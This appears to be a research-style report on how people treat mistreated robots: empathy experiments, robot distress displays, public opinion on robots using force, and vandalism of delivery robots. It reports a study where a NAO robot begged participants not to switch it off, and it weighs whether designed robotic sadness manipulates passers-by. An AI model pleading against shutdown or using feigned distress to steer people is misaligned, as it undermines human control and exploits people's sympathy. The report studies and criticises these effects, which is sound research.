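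A helpful robot may also make people less helpful. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why We See Rescue Robots as Helpers, Not Heroes* describes experiments by Huang and Fangyuan Chen, who found that robots helping in disasters don't inspire people as human rescuers do and can make people less willing to help others. They measured outcomes such as willingness to join a charity clothing drive, which is very different from lifting a fallen robot. Still, the findings are a reason not to assume that people will copy a robot that sets a good example.

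### Robots that cry out, beg or protest

The Yale participants watched somebody else mistreat a robot, but Marieke Wieringa, who wrote her doctoral thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands, asked some people to do it themselves. Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* describes her experiments, in which some participants watched videos of people treating robots well or badly and others had to shake a robot hard. The robot either stayed silent or made pitiful sounds. People had little trouble shaking a silent robot but were less willing to shake one again after it had reacted as if in pain.

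In one test, participants could shorten a boring task by shaking a robot for longer. Most shook it without hesitation when it was silent, but once it made pitiful sounds, they chose to do more of the boring task instead.

Wieringa's experiment bears on the kicker more directly than the Yale experiment does, because the person who hears the distress is also causing it. But the participants shook the robot because a researcher had asked them to, and most presumably had no wish to hurt anything. A man who kicks a robot on the street to make his friends laugh may find a whimper funny. *Too good to be true* (2024) reports that people responded in mixed ways when a robot outside the laboratory asked its abusers to stop.

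Robots' displays of distress seem to change people's behaviour more than their beliefs. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) found that people thought a robot was more capable of feeling pain when they saw someone harm it. They found no evidence that this effect depended on the robot's ability to detect and simulate emotions. If the same is true of passers-by, the kick will already have made the first robot seem more capable of pain, and sad animations on the second may add little to that impression.

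A robot's pleas can also influence people who are doing nothing wrong. The World Economic Forum (2018) described an experiment in which participants had to decide whether to switch off a NAO, the humanoid model in Garcia Goo and colleagues' videos. When it begged them not to, they took about three times as long to decide, and 13 left it on. Authorised people switch robots off every day. If a second robot pleaded for a robot that a technician was shutting down for repair, the false alarm might annoy her and also make her hesitate over a machine with a damaged battery.

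Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz studied robotic displays of protest and distress several years earlier, in *How robots can affect human behavior*. *Emotionally Expressive Robots* (2025), which is about children's behaviour towards robots, cites their paper. In this research, the robot usually speaks up for itself. A bystander robot would protest at someone's treatment of another machine, which people might find less self-interested or simply stranger.

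### The experiment nobody seems to have done

There appears to be no published experiment in which a robot objects to a person abusing another robot, or gets in that person's way. Connolly and colleagues' sad robots turned towards the victim, not the abuser, and any effect they had came from influencing a human onlooker. Of the six levels of response, their behaviour is closest to an appeal to people nearby.

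Neither that experiment nor Tan and colleagues' could have shown whether an intervention stops the abuse, because the abuser was a confederate following a script. Tan and colleagues mention that he departed from it slightly in a few sessions, partly because participants intervened, but the abuse still escalated in the same order. Both experiments measure whether people try to stop the abuse, but an operator would also want to know whether intervening makes the abuser leave, laugh or turn on the person who spoke up.

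Most later research does not study the second robot. Studies since 2024 are often larger, but they examine robots that need help or that people have been asked to harm. To find out what the second robot should do, researchers would have to tempt participants to mistreat a robot, perhaps one that keeps spoiling their work, as in the Yale pilot. They could then compare how participants behave when there is no second robot, when it does nothing, when it looks sad and when it says "Please stop". They could later test having it block the participant, using a robot too light to hurt anyone. Such a study would need careful ethical review because it would provoke people into behaving badly, as the Yale pilot did unintentionally.

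### Is it manipulative for a robot to look sad?

Even if a sad display on the second robot did get people to help, there would still be an objection to using it. The company that designed the display knows the robot isn't sad, but wants passers-by to pity it so that they will protect the company's property for free. Wieringa expects companies to exploit this kind of pity eventually, and gives the example of a virtual pet that its owner has to pay to feed.

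Hearing a sad story can make people much more likely to help a robot. In *Robot Vulnerability and the Elicitation of User Empathy* (2024), online participants chose whether to keep helping a robot through a series of steps. By the fifth step, 69 of the 103 people who had heard a sad story were still helping, compared with 40 of the 102 who had heard a neutral one. Nearly everyone who said they felt sorry for the robot agreed to help it.

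The experiments suggest that knowing a robot has no feelings does little to protect people from being influenced by its display of emotion. People who knew they were shaking a machine still gave up an easy way out of a boring task when it whimpered. If the Yale result is genuine, people also acted on the robots' sadness without reporting any more empathy. A defender of the display could say that it deceives nobody, since adults know that a delivery robot has no feelings, but an influence that people don't notice is harder for them to judge and resist than a false statement, which they can at least check.

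In the experiment with the pleading NAO, people were more likely to leave the robot on if it had not been sociable beforehand. The researchers thought its sudden outburst might have caught them off guard. The World Economic Forum took this as a sign that people may be largely immune to such manipulation when they are prepared for it. That offers some reassurance, but it helps the case for giving robots displays of sadness less than it seems to. If the displays work mainly by surprise, they will stop working once every delivery robot on the street has one.

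A better defence is that a display can be a signal rather than a lie. Most of Wieringa's participants agreed that robots should respond realistically to mistreatment, because this signals that violence is not OK. On this view, a robot's sad face is a bit like the red man at a pedestrian crossing, which isn't a lie even though no man is waiting there. But unlike the sad face, the red man doesn't work by making people feel sorry for him. A company that only wants to signal that kicking is unacceptable can have its robot say so in a neutral voice.

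Good purposes don't fully answer the objection either, because the passer-by takes the risk. In the laboratory, somebody who defended Cozmo risked an awkward silence at worst. On the pavement, a company that uses pity to draw a stranger towards a violent man exposes her to injury to save an axle. An honest request would expose her to the same danger, but she could better judge whether an axle is worth it. While the man is still there, the second robot probably shouldn't ask passers-by to do anything except keep their distance.

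Once the person mistreating the robot has gone, the company can ask for help without pretence, though fewer people may respond. In the online study, 56 of the 103 people given a funny story kept helping to the fifth step, fewer than with the sad story but more than with the neutral one. A fallen delivery robot needs only one person to lift it once, so it matters less that people tire of neutral requests. Many participants in Tan and colleagues' study righted Cozmo because they wanted it to work or didn't like the mess.

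Wieringa wants governments to set rules on when robots may express emotions, but she opposes a complete ban because emotional robots could be useful, for instance in therapy. Neuroscience News reports similar advice from the Imperial College study, that designers should avoid making AI agents too human-like. A rule for delivery robots could allow them to display only conditions they are really in, such as being stuck, damaged or switched off. This would rule out the sad animations at Yale and Cozmo's shutdown, the reaction that distressed people most in 2018, because Cozmo was working properly and only appeared to shut down.

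## What people think of robot mistreatment and of robots that use force

When a person kicks a robot and a second robot responds, bystanders will judge both the kick and the response. Their opinions matter because the operator needs their tolerance to keep its robots on the street, and the politicians who write the rules need their votes. Researchers know a fair amount about how people judge the kick, mostly from showing them videos, but much less about how they would judge the response.

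### Anger on behalf of humanlike robots

*Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, from October 2025, and Yang and colleagues' January 2026 paper almost certainly describe the same study. Both report 201 participants with an average age of 43.60, including 107 men and 93 women, and both give the same average for anger. The January paper cites the October one as earlier research that agrees with its findings, but if the data are the same, that agreement is not independent evidence.

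Each participant watched one of three online videos, each about 35 seconds long. In one, a person tore the legs off a spider-like robot, one at a time. In the other two, people laughed at a robot and kicked and pushed it until it stumbled and fell. One of these videos showed a two-legged robot and the other showed a humanoid, the Unitree G1. Software analyzed the participants' facial expressions through their webcams, and the participants then rated the robot and their own feelings.

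| Average per viewer | Spider | Two-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| How human the robot seemed | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
| Anger | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Guilt | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Brief angry expressions | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

Viewers were clearly angrier about the two robots that walked like people, but the videos differed in more than the robot's shape. The amount of damage can't explain the result, because the spider robot lost its legs and still caused the least anger. The laughter might explain it, since some viewers may have been angry at people for enjoying a robot's mistreatment.

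The researchers also asked whether the "uncanny valley", the unease that almost-human robots can cause, would reduce people's concern, and found that it didn't. The two-legged robot gave viewers the most shivers but made them about as angry as the humanoid did. The researchers suggest that its in-between appearance even heightened moral concern, because its video produced the most angry expressions. But viewers of that video averaged less than one fleeting angry expression each, and the anger viewers reported didn't peak for that robot.

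Yang and colleagues then divided the participants by moral outlook. The "more progressive" half gave care and fairness more weight relative to loyalty, authority and purity. This half was somewhat more willing to be physically close to the robot, but outlook had no reliable effect on anger. The two halves did differ in how they explained their views. Among the less progressive viewers of the two walking robots, about 40% supported some form of legal protection and 60% opposed it, often because they saw a robot as somebody's property. More progressive viewers of the same robots tended to support protection only under certain conditions, such as robots becoming sentient. Among people who saw the spider, the most common view was that property law was enough, but some wanted rules anyway because they feared that people who are cruel to machines may become cruel to living things.

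Both the more and the less progressive halves condemned the character of the people who kicked the walking robots, and the more progressive half did so more fiercely. So judging the abuser's character sets the less progressive half apart less than the paper's summary suggests. Yang and colleagues recommend fitting messages to the audience, with "respect" and "order" for one group and the shape of the future for the other. A city could try this on posters, but a delivery robot couldn't tailor its messages this way because it can't tell a stranger's moral outlook.

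Both papers describe these reactions as protective, although participants had no chance to protect a robot. One participant wrote that the robot "should be able to defend itself from such abuse", but no participants were asked whether another robot should defend it.

### What people write under the videos

In *Sympathy as a Lens for Human–Robot Interaction*, Tolj, Neef and Bruno (2026) studied what people say about robot abuse when researchers haven't asked them. They analysed 103,413 of the comments they collected from 13 YouTube videos. Of these, 58,826 were about humanoids, 27,193 about delivery robots and 17,394 about animal-like robots. All the delivery robot videos came from one channel, Film The Robots LA, which specialises in showing robots in difficulty.

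Six programs labelled each comment as positive, neutral or negative. One used a word list, two were language models tuned on tweets, and three were general-purpose language models. All six agreed on only 27,427 comments, about a quarter of the total, and most of those were negative whatever kind of robot the video showed. The association between the kind of robot and the labels was very weak, never exceeding 0.085 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

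A comment labelled negative could express either sympathy for robots or fear of them. The researchers told the general-purpose models to count pity and moral condemnation as negative, but also remarks about robots remembering the abuse and taking revenge. Where all six programs agreed, the negative comments no longer included these science-fiction remarks, and phrases such as "stop bullying" were common. Even there, "poor Austin", a reference to one of the delivery robots, appeared only 224 times in 6,389 comments. Tolj and colleagues conclude that most of the comments express concern for the robots' well-being, but their labels can't establish that.

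About 61% of the comments came from two Boston Dynamics videos in which employees test the company's own robots. One video mostly shows the humanoid robot Atlas walking and lifting boxes, but the most-liked comments focused on the moments when an employee pushed it. Much of the outrage in this study was therefore about treatment that the robots' owner had authorised. If a company used public outrage to teach its robots to recognise mistreatment, the robots would raise false alarms.

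The finding that the kind of robot hardly matters seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' results and with an experiment by Mattiassi and colleagues, which Tolj and colleagues describe. In that experiment, people felt most empathy for a cat, some for humanoid and animal-like robots, and little or none for machine-like robots. One likely reason for the difference is that experimenters assign people to videos, whereas YouTube viewers choose what to watch and whether to comment. One video of Austin had about 650 views for every comment, and the people who felt nothing presumably didn't comment. The delivery robots also had LED eyes and names, which may be enough to make people pity a box on wheels.

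The YouTube study is useful for the pavement case because it includes delivery robots. It shows that strangers can sympathize with a delivery robot that is kicked, but not how many passers-by would.

### Customers who feel sorry and customers who join in

In *Witnessing robot mistreatment* (*Journal of Retailing and Consumer Services*, 2025), Taeshik Gong, a marketing professor at Hanyang University in South Korea, studied how customers react when they see another customer mistreat a service robot. According to Times Higher Education's *Revealing Psychological Pathways Shaping Behavior of Customer Witnessing Robot Mistreatment* (2026), a sponsored account of the research, he found two reactions. One is "behavioral contagion", in which witnesses come to see rudeness to the robot as normal. The other is empathy, in which they feel concern for the robot and become more inclined to help.

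*How do people react when seeing a robot being mistreated?* (2025) reports on more than 500 volunteers who watched short videos of customers with robots. Gong's team measured how willing the volunteers were to be rude or to help. Humanlike features, such as expressive eyes and a natural voice, strengthened empathy and made people less willing to be rude. People who cared more about being moral were less susceptible to contagion, in which seeing others be rude makes a person more willing to be rude. Empathy and contagion could also arise together, so a witness might pity the robot and still learn that others don't mind people shoving it.

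Mistreatment can spread to people who see it, so a bystander robot has a reason to object even if the person kicking the other robot ignores it. A teenager watching from the bus stop would at least learn that somebody disapproves. Gong recommends signs, scripted staff responses and recorded reminders for much the same purpose. However, his team tested only the influence of the robot's design and the witness's values, so it is still a guess that a reminder would work. The teenager might also laugh at a reminder that came from a robot.

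In *Customer Reactions to Robot Mistreatment Could Redefine Service Culture* (Willing, 2025), Gong also warns that normalising disrespect for robots "risks lowering the threshold for mistreatment of employees". Kant had a similar worry about cruelty to animals. Gong says only that disrespect for robots may have this effect, and a questionnaire about willingness to be rude to a robot can't show that it does.

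### Comparing robots with computers and people

A rating of 4 for anger means little by itself, because people might be just as angry about a smashed laptop or far angrier about an injured person. So some researchers have shown people different victims being treated in similar ways.

*This robot stinks! Differences between perceived mistreatment of robot and computer partners* compared mistreatment of a robot with mistreatment of a computer, with its 80 participants in the room. They pretended to be shipwreck survivors and chose supplies for their lifeboat, while either a NAO robot or a computer showing a similar face recorded their answers and got two of them wrong. A confederate either responded neutrally or insulted the machine with remarks such as "This robot is stupid".

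After the insults, participants thought the robot had been mistreated more than the computer, and they felt more sympathy for the robot. But when NAO apologised, it also hid its face in its arm as though wiping away tears, which the computer couldn't do, and this gesture may explain some of the sympathy. The 2026 smart speaker experiment also gives some reason to doubt that having a robot's body matters this much.

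A second comparison avoids this problem because NAO followed the same script whether or not the confederate insulted it. Participants thought NAO had more emotional capability when the confederate insulted it. Wieringa and colleagues found something similar when people saw someone harm a robot. If abuse itself makes a robot seem more capable of feeling, a witness's impression that the robot is suffering is poor evidence that it is.

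Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, compared the abuse of a robot with the abuse of a human. They used videos from Corridor Digital, a special-effects company that had parodied Boston Dynamics' demonstrations by filming people bullying an actor in a motion-capture suit, then replacing him with a computer-generated Atlas robot. The researchers could therefore show the same kicks, insults and gunshots with either a man or a robot as the victim.

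They cut the footage into 16 clips, 14 of which showed abuse. Participants rated each action on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" (1) through "unacceptable" (2) and "frowned upon" (3) to "required" (7). The 59 people who saw the man rated the abuse 2.40 on average, and the 68 who saw the robot rated it 2.53. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

That doesn't prove that people see no difference. The researchers had excluded 39 people who thought the footage was unrealistic or had seen it before. With everyone included, people were slightly more accepting of the abuse of the robot, although this difference wasn't statistically significant either. Participants also didn't know what the robot could feel. Boston Dynamics now adds a notice to its videos saying that such treatment "does not irritate or harm the robot", and viewers who had read it might have judged the abuse less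 harshly.

In *Can Robots Be Bullied?*, Sanoubari, Young and colleagues (2021) asked an online sample about videos in which the victim was either a robot or a human. The researchers were considering whether robots could help teach children to step in when classmates are bullied. Most participants described both kinds of bullying as wrong, but they associated the robot's treatment with bullying less strongly and were less willing to intervene. They also differed in how they excused the two kinds of bullying, and psychologists call this kind of excusing moral disengagement.

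These results are compatible, because people can think it nasty to kick a robot and still see no reason to risk a confrontation over it. Operators therefore shouldn't take public disapproval of robot abuse to mean that passers-by will help, or that robots have permission to intervene when passers-by don't.

### When the robot hits back

The last two clips in Bartneck and Keijsers' experiment are more relevant to a robot that uses force. In these, the victim, either a man or a robot, fought back by taking away a hockey stick and throwing it down, and by hitting and kicking the bullies. Participants gave the man's response an average of 3.74, close to "discretionary" (4), and the robot's 2.99, almost exactly "frowned upon" (3). The difference was statistically significant, even though the movements were identical and everyone had already watched 14 clips of provocation.

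The difference disappeared when the researchers took into account how abusive each participant thought the response was. They conclude that people objected to the robot's response because they saw it as more abusive. But calling an act abusive is already close to calling it unacceptable, so we still need to know why the same kick looks more abusive when a robot delivers it.

Bartneck and Keijsers suggest that people may think robots deserve protection from harm but have no right to defend themselves. They compare this with an earlier study by Kahn and colleagues, in which a humanoid robot protested as a researcher shut it in a closet. Just over half of the 15-year-olds interviewed thought it was wrong to hurt the robot, but fewer than one in ten thought it was wrong to own or sell one. Many people hold similar views about animals. People may also object to robots fighting back because they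 expect robots to be more rational than humans, and so excuse their anger less, or because a fighting robot reminds them of films in which machines take over.

Each explanation has different implications for a bystander robot. If people deny robots a right of self-defence because they think of them as animals or property, they might still accept a robot that acts on its owner's behalf. If they object to anger, they might accept a calm second robot more readily than a victim that lashes out. But if they are frightened of robots that hit people, it makes no difference whom the robot is defending. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because its footage never contains more than one robot. For now, an operator should expect people to tolerate less force from its robot than from a human employee.

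### Robots that defend people

The survey by Cooney and colleagues seems more favourable to robots that use force, but the robots in it defend people. The researchers surveyed 304 people in Japan and 307 in the United States, and kept 299 and 249 valid responses. Each participant watched eight animated videos, each eight seconds long, in which a defender steps in to protect a victim from an attacker. After each video, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether they could accept the actions of the defender "who comes to the aid of the person being attacked".

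Five of the videos involved only non-lethal force. In three of these, a human attacker faced a human defender, a humanoid robot or a self-driving car. In the other two, the attacker was a humanoid robot, and the defender was a human or another humanoid robot. In the remaining three videos, a human attacker used lethal force, and a humanoid robot responded with lethal force, pushed him or disarmed him.

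People were most willing to accept the robot that pushed or disarmed a lethal attacker, and least willing to accept the car and the robot that used lethal force. Even so, average approval fell below the neutral midpoint only for the car in Japan. Japanese participants preferred a human defender to a robot, while Americans had no significant preference. Americans were more accepting than Japanese participants of the robot's lethal force, but less accepting of the robot that pushed or disarmed a lethal attacker.

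The comparison between countries is weak. Cooney and colleagues recruited the Japanese participants through an agency and the Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They discarded 58 American responses but only five Japanese ones. About two-thirds of the Americans were men, and they acknowledge that men tend to favour firearms and the use of force more than women do. The preference for restrained force over lethal force is more convincing because it appeared in both countries.

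These findings do not show that people would approve of a robot pushing a man to protect another robot. The victim in every video was a person, and participants read a reminder of this in the question each time. One video showed a humanoid stopping another humanoid, but the second robot was the attacker. Approval was also highest when somebody's life was in danger and the robot did less harm than the attacker threatened to do. The pavement case is the reverse, because the robot would risk injuring the kicker to prevent damage to an axle.

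Two further details suggest that approval would be lower for a delivery robot on the pavement. The defender most like it was the self-driving car, also a vehicle, and people liked the car less than the humanoid even when both used the same non-lethal force. The animations also made it clear who was attacking whom. A real robot might push a technician or someone who had come to help, and participants never had to consider whether they would accept that.

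Cooney and colleagues mention an earlier video study by Gallimore and colleagues that raises a similar doubt about location. Participants watched a large sentry robot guard a checkpoint with a strobe light, and they preferred its use in a military setting to its use in a public one. People who are reluctant to meet a robot with a strobe light in public may also be reluctant to meet one that pushes people.

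Cooney and colleagues suggest a study that would come closer to the pavement case. It would compare how people judge a robot's use of force when someone attacks a nurse robot, whose loss could lead to deaths, and when someone attacks a cleaning robot. If people approved of force only for the nurse robot, they would presumably be thinking of its patients.

### How far an operator can rely on opinions

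Operators can use surveys like these to learn which responses people say they would accept, and so which ones are likely to bring complaints. The surveys are much less reliable for predicting behaviour, because someone who rates a kick as "unacceptable" may still do nothing when they see one. In Tan and colleagues' laboratory experiment, nobody explicitly told the confederate to stop, although many people disliked what he was doing.

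Videos may also produce weaker reactions than physical robots do, but the evidence is mixed. Bartneck and Keijsers cite one of their earlier experiments, in which people punished a physical robot less severely than a virtual copy of it. Other researchers have found no difference between the two. We therefore can't assume that people on a pavement would react like the people in these surveys, only more strongly.

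Popular opinion is an even poorer guide to whether a robot has interests. Tolj and colleagues describe a study by Küster and colleagues in which people watched videos of robot abuse. The viewers rated an animal-like robot that opened a door as more conscious than a humanoid, but thought the humanoid deserved more compassion. If moral status depends on the capacity to feel, then by their own ratings the humanoid had the weaker claim to compassion. A company that followed their reactions would protect whichever of its robots looked most like a person.

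People's opinions deserve more weight when the question is what they themselves must put up with. A pedestrian has no special insight into whether a delivery robot can suffer, but she has a say in whether it may film her, shout at her or block her way. Her objection counts even without a theory to support it. None of these studies showed people the same kick followed by each of the six levels of response and asked which they would accept from a robot on their own street. An operator could run such a study.

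## What happens to robots in streets and shops

A case similar to the pavement one happened in Hollister, California, in late May 2026. Robots from the company Daxbot were surveying the city's sidewalks when a man went up to one and appeared to strike it. He then struck a second robot, which recorded the encounter, and poured what police believe was beer over it, according to CBS News' *California pair accused of hitting, pouring beer on robots analyzing sidewalks*.

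It isn't clear whether the second robot filmed the attack on the first or only what happened next. It seems to have only recorded, but the man hit it too. We can't conclude that the recording provoked him, since he may have hit whichever robot was within reach. But anyone who designs a bystander robot has to allow for the chance that the attacker will hit it too.

### Who attacks delivery robots, and why

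Most of the attacks in the news are on delivery robots. The Business Times lists several from the past year. A crowd in Los Angeles surrounded and pounded one, a man in Miami tried to throw one off a bridge, and three men in Sacramento filmed themselves toppling another and slamming it on the pavement. Wilkins, in *Delivery Robot Companies in Trouble as Bot Become Targets for Vandalism*, describes similar cases in Britain. Somebody covered two Uber Eats robots in Sheffield with graffiti reading "off our streets", and two men in Leeds were filmed throwing a robot into a bush.

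The Sheffield graffiti is clearly a protest, but the motives in other cases are less clear. The Sacramento men captioned their video "Protecting the world from AI". It drew nearly 2.5 million views, so they may have cared more about the audience than about AI. Lindsay Ouellette, a psychologist who studies how people treat robots, told The Business Times that the hope of going viral can motivate abuse. She also asked college students what it would take for them to kick a delivery robot, and one in five said they would consider it for only US$100, though people who say this in a survey might not actually do it.

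Eunisses Hernandez, a Los Angeles councillor whose district has many delivery robots, thinks people vandalise them out of frustration. She says the robots are the closest many residents get offline to AI and the companies behind it.

Similar resentments existed in Berkeley years earlier, when a start-up called Kiwibot ran small delivery robots around the University of California campus. The Bold Italic's *Why Do I Want to Kick Those Cute Little Food-Delivery Robots?* reports that student representatives condemned the company for paying the robots' supervisors in Colombia less than $2 an hour. Others associated the robots with a tech industry that was pushing people out of their homes. The writer badly wanted to kick one over and admitted that she didn't exactly understand why. Since she couldn't explain her own urge, we should be cautious about inferring a stranger's motive from a short clip.

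A person who kicks a robot may not be attacking it. In April 2026 a delivery robot bumped into Li Gordon-Washington from behind at a street corner in Philadelphia, and she kicked it by reflex. It kept coming at her "once or twice more", she told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and she ended up with a scratch. The robot weighs about 150 pounds, according to its maker, Avride. A second robot that detected only the kick would probably have raised a false alarm, and if it had then told her to stop, the company would have been scolding a woman its own robot had just hit.

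### How often it happens

Nobody seems to publish a rate of attacks on the robots now in service. The analyst who counts about 5,000 of them in the United States says they deliver "mostly without incident" but doesn't give the number of incidents.

Journalists tend to repeat a figure from Kiwibot. Its chief executive, Felipe Chávez, told The Bold Italic that the company had reports of vandalism during about 1,600 of its 80,000 deliveries in Berkeley, or 2%. At that rate, a robot making ten deliveries a day would have had vandalism reported about every five days.

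The figure most likely dates from the winter of 2019–20, although Wilkins repeated it in 2026. Chávez gave it around the time Kiwibot was stopping for the university's winter break. The New York Times' *Burrito Delivered by Bot, as Long as Students Don't Trap It* (2019) had put the company's total at more than 60,000 deliveries that November.

Chávez also didn't say who reported the vandalism or whether tipping a robot over counted. Kiwibot's robots were about the size of a picnic basket and worked mostly around one campus. Avride's are much heavier and harder to topple, which might mean fewer incidents in Philadelphia, but people there may also be angrier about AI than Berkeley students were in 2019. So we can't use the old rate to estimate the current one, even roughly.

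Police records include only the attacks that people report. Jasmine Reilly, a spokesperson for the Philadelphia police, told The Business Times that without a report, "we won't know anything about it". Chicago has added a category to 311, its line for non-emergency requests, so that residents can report concerns about the roughly 100 delivery robots there, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*. The city will probably learn more from these reports about problems the robots cause than about people mistreating them.

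Viral videos are even less useful for estimating a rate, because nobody films the thousands of trips on which nothing happens. Researchers could estimate the rate by following robots and recording everything. The students who collected data for *Robots Among Us* (2022) did something like this in San José. They kept their distance to avoid influencing passers-by, and noted close calls and people's reactions. But they observed for only 12 hours. If they had seen 30 deliveries in that time, then at Kiwibot's rate they would have expected less than one act of vandalism.

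### Stopping, waiting and alerting a human

When someone interferes with an Avride robot, it stops and waits, and a remote employee may get an alert. The company, quoted by Fox News, describes these alerts as covering attempts to steal the robot or get into its cargo compartment. A single kick that leaves the robot standing might not trigger one.

Other companies hope that a friendly appearance will prevent attacks. Serve Robotics gives its robots round white eyes and human names, and its chief executive, Ali Kashani, says vandalism was "very top of mind" when the company designed them. Kiwibot's robots had faces that could wink and show hearts, but some high-school skaters kept harassing them, so Chávez arranged to meet the skaters. The meeting was probably a better way to object than anything a robot could have said, but it depended on knowing who the skaters were.

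Stopping is the safest response for a robot in most encounters, but a stopped robot can still get in people's way. The Los Angeles Times' *Crowbar attacks, kid mischief, dog pee* (2022) describes a group of Starship robots that got stuck behind discarded scooters at another University of California campus. Students tried to clear a path and became irritated when the robots didn't move. The students probably didn't realise that the robots were waiting for them to stop walking back and forth in front.

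In an Arizona case reported in June 2026, a delivery robot came across an armed police operation and stayed until it ended, so officers had to change their plan for entering a house. According to Mediafax's *Un robot de livrări a refuzat să părăsească zona*, the owners said the robot had stopped and waited as they intended. A robot that stopped beside a fallen one could block a pavement in the same way, even if nobody had programmed it to obstruct anyone.

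None of these policies has one robot respond to the mistreatment of another. Avride may well be right that people usually leave within a minute or so when its robots just wait, as they normally do. Its experience can't show whether an objection from a second robot would make people leave sooner or stay longer to argue with it.

### When footage reaches the police

The best-documented case began in February 2023, when Serve learned that two men had tried to steal one of its robots in Hollywood. They had loaded it into a truck, but the robot drove off. 404 Media's *Food Delivery Robots Are Feeding Camera Footage to the LAPD* cites emails showing that the robot's remote driver sent the video to Los Angeles police in March, without waiting for a subpoena. Serve supplied footage again in July, after police had issued a subpoena. Both men were convicted, according to 404 Media.

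Accounts differ on how much the video contributed to the arrests. A detective on the case told 404 Media that there is "no way of identifying the perpetrators" without it, and CBS News' *LAPD addresses using food delivery robot video footage in recent arrest* also says the footage led to the arrests. But Serve's head of communications said police had come to the scene and arrested the suspects. If she is right, the video may have been more useful in court than in catching the suspects.

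In Hollister, police arrested two men the following Sunday, one on suspicion of resisting arrest and the other on suspicion of possessing a dagger. They identified the men as suspects in the attacks on the robots only later, and it isn't clear whether the second robot's recording helped.

Video doesn't guarantee that the police will act. A witness filmed someone kicking an Uber Eats delivery robot in Philadelphia in March 2026, and the local television station 6abc reported it in *Uber Eats delivery robot gets kicked in Center City Philadelphia*. The police were still not investigating on 1 April, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The police said that vandals could face a criminal mischief charge or a code violation, depending on the damage and the circumstances. The robot had shown no obvious damage, so a recording from a second robot probably wouldn't have changed the outcome.

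People sometimes call the police themselves when someone attacks a robot. In July 2026 a man climbed onto a Waymo robotaxi at a busy Los Angeles junction and pulled pieces off its roof sensor. Officers responded to a report of a disturbance and booked him on suspicion of vandalism, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shirtless man arrested after police say he climbed, vandalized a Waymo* (2026). A report from a second robot would be more useful on an empty street at night.

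Recording may also deter people, though the evidence is thin. The writer in The Bold Italic says she never kicked a robot partly because the robots had cameras and it wasn't worth getting arrested. The men in Sacramento published their own video, so a robot's camera is unlikely to have worried them.

Companies differ over which incidents they report to the police. Starship reported the Sheffield graffiti. Serve's stated policy, quoted in Futurism's *Dudes Arrested for Trying to Steal Entire Uber Eats Delivery Robot*, is to report violent incidents and "serious criminal conduct that may put public safety at risk". Kashani says the company very rarely calls the police and doesn't want to use their resources for vandalism. But Serve's emails show that it has raised other incidents with them. In January 2023 it told a sergeant that a driver had repeatedly rammed one of its robots, wedging it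 into a parking structure, and that the company had video.

People in the background of these videos have received less attention. Serve says it deletes footage regularly, but when 404 Media investigated, Serve's privacy policy dealt with customers, not passersby. Chris Gilliard, who studies surveillance, asked whether the company would refuse if police wanted to watch a particular area. Hollister officials had assured residents that Daxbot's robots did not collect personal data, which is hard to reconcile with a recording of a man attacking one.

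Los Angeles police responded to the criticism in October 2023 by saying that robot companies provide footage only when they are the victims of a crime. This would cover the pavement case, where both robots have the same owner. But if the second robot belonged to a rival company, that company would only be a witness, so the statement would not seem to cover its footage.

### The arrest in Philadelphia

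Carolyn Marvin's arrest on 14 October 2026 shows that a report of mistreatment can be misleading. The report alleged "criminal mischief", the charge Philadelphia police mention for vandalism, but Marvin hadn't damaged anything. According to Hunt, officers asked her to let the robot pass and arrested her only after she repeatedly refused.

It isn't publicly known who made the report. Marvin suspects someone in the crowd, according to Head Topics' *The Arrested Woman Who Won't Let The Robots Pass*, a copy of CNN's story. Uber declined to comment to Hunt, so the report could also have come from the company's staff.

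A second robot at the scene would have seen Marvin step in front of the first robot, move whenever it moved, and keep this up for ten minutes or more. "I wasn't impeding any persons," she said. "I was impeding a machine." A bored teenager might do the same. The main differences are that Marvin talks to passers-by about delivery workers' jobs and takes care to leave room for pedestrians.

A robot might pick up some of this with a microphone, but its software would have to understand her reasons and judge that she meant them. People disagree about whether she was mistreating the robot, and her right to protest doesn't depend on whether a machine can recognise a protest. An employee watching the live video would be more likely to recognise it, particularly since videos of Marvin's earlier protests had circulated online.

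If a robot had classed the woman's protest as vandalism and reported it automatically, the report could have led to her being handcuffed, which would also have been out of proportion to what she was doing. Wilkins (2026), in *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot*, calls the protest a peaceful stand, and at worst it delayed someone's lunch.

### When a robot asks people to stop

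Field researchers avoid some of the problems with news reports because they decide where to watch before anything happens. In 2015 Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues described how children under ten treated a human-sized robot in a Japanese shopping mall. Children kicked it, punched it and bent its joints, and some continued after it asked them to stop, according to VICE's *When Humans Bully Robots, There Will Be Consequences*.

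Some of these children thought of the robot as human-like and abused it anyway, so Nomura doubts that a human-like appearance does much to reduce abuse. His team recommended teaching children in school what robots are and how to treat them. Pericle Salvini, an Italian researcher, had seen similar behaviour at a public demonstration in South Korea, where young people were extremely curious about a robot and often aggressive towards it.

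Brščić and colleagues, who also worked in a Japanese shopping centre, had their robot escape towards adults instead of arguing with the children, presumably because children behave better when adults are near. A second robot can't replace an adult, but in a shop it could fetch a member of staff, who is usually close by and could deal with the children.

Adults ignore robots' objections too. *Too good to be true* studied whether people accept free cookies, but it also contains one of the few records of a robot objecting to strangers. Researchers at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand put a Nao, a small humanoid robot, on a table in university buildings, where it offered cookies to people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Twenty-one people stole cookies. Nine touched the robot without permission, and eight of them pressed its power button repeatedly.

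The Nao robot offering cookies told people "Do not touch me" or "Do not take a cookie without my permission". Two people quickly walked away. Most of the others were amused and went on touching it until the experimenters came over and told them to stop. In another part of the study, a man offered the same cookies, and nobody touched him or stole from him.

The researchers suggest that the robot's objections may have encouraged some people, who found them funny. That is plausible, but the study had no silent Nao for comparison, so we don't know how many people would have carried on, or for how long, if the robot had said nothing. The team hadn't planned to study abuse and didn't interview the people responsible. Stealing a cookie is also much less serious than kicking over a delivery robot.

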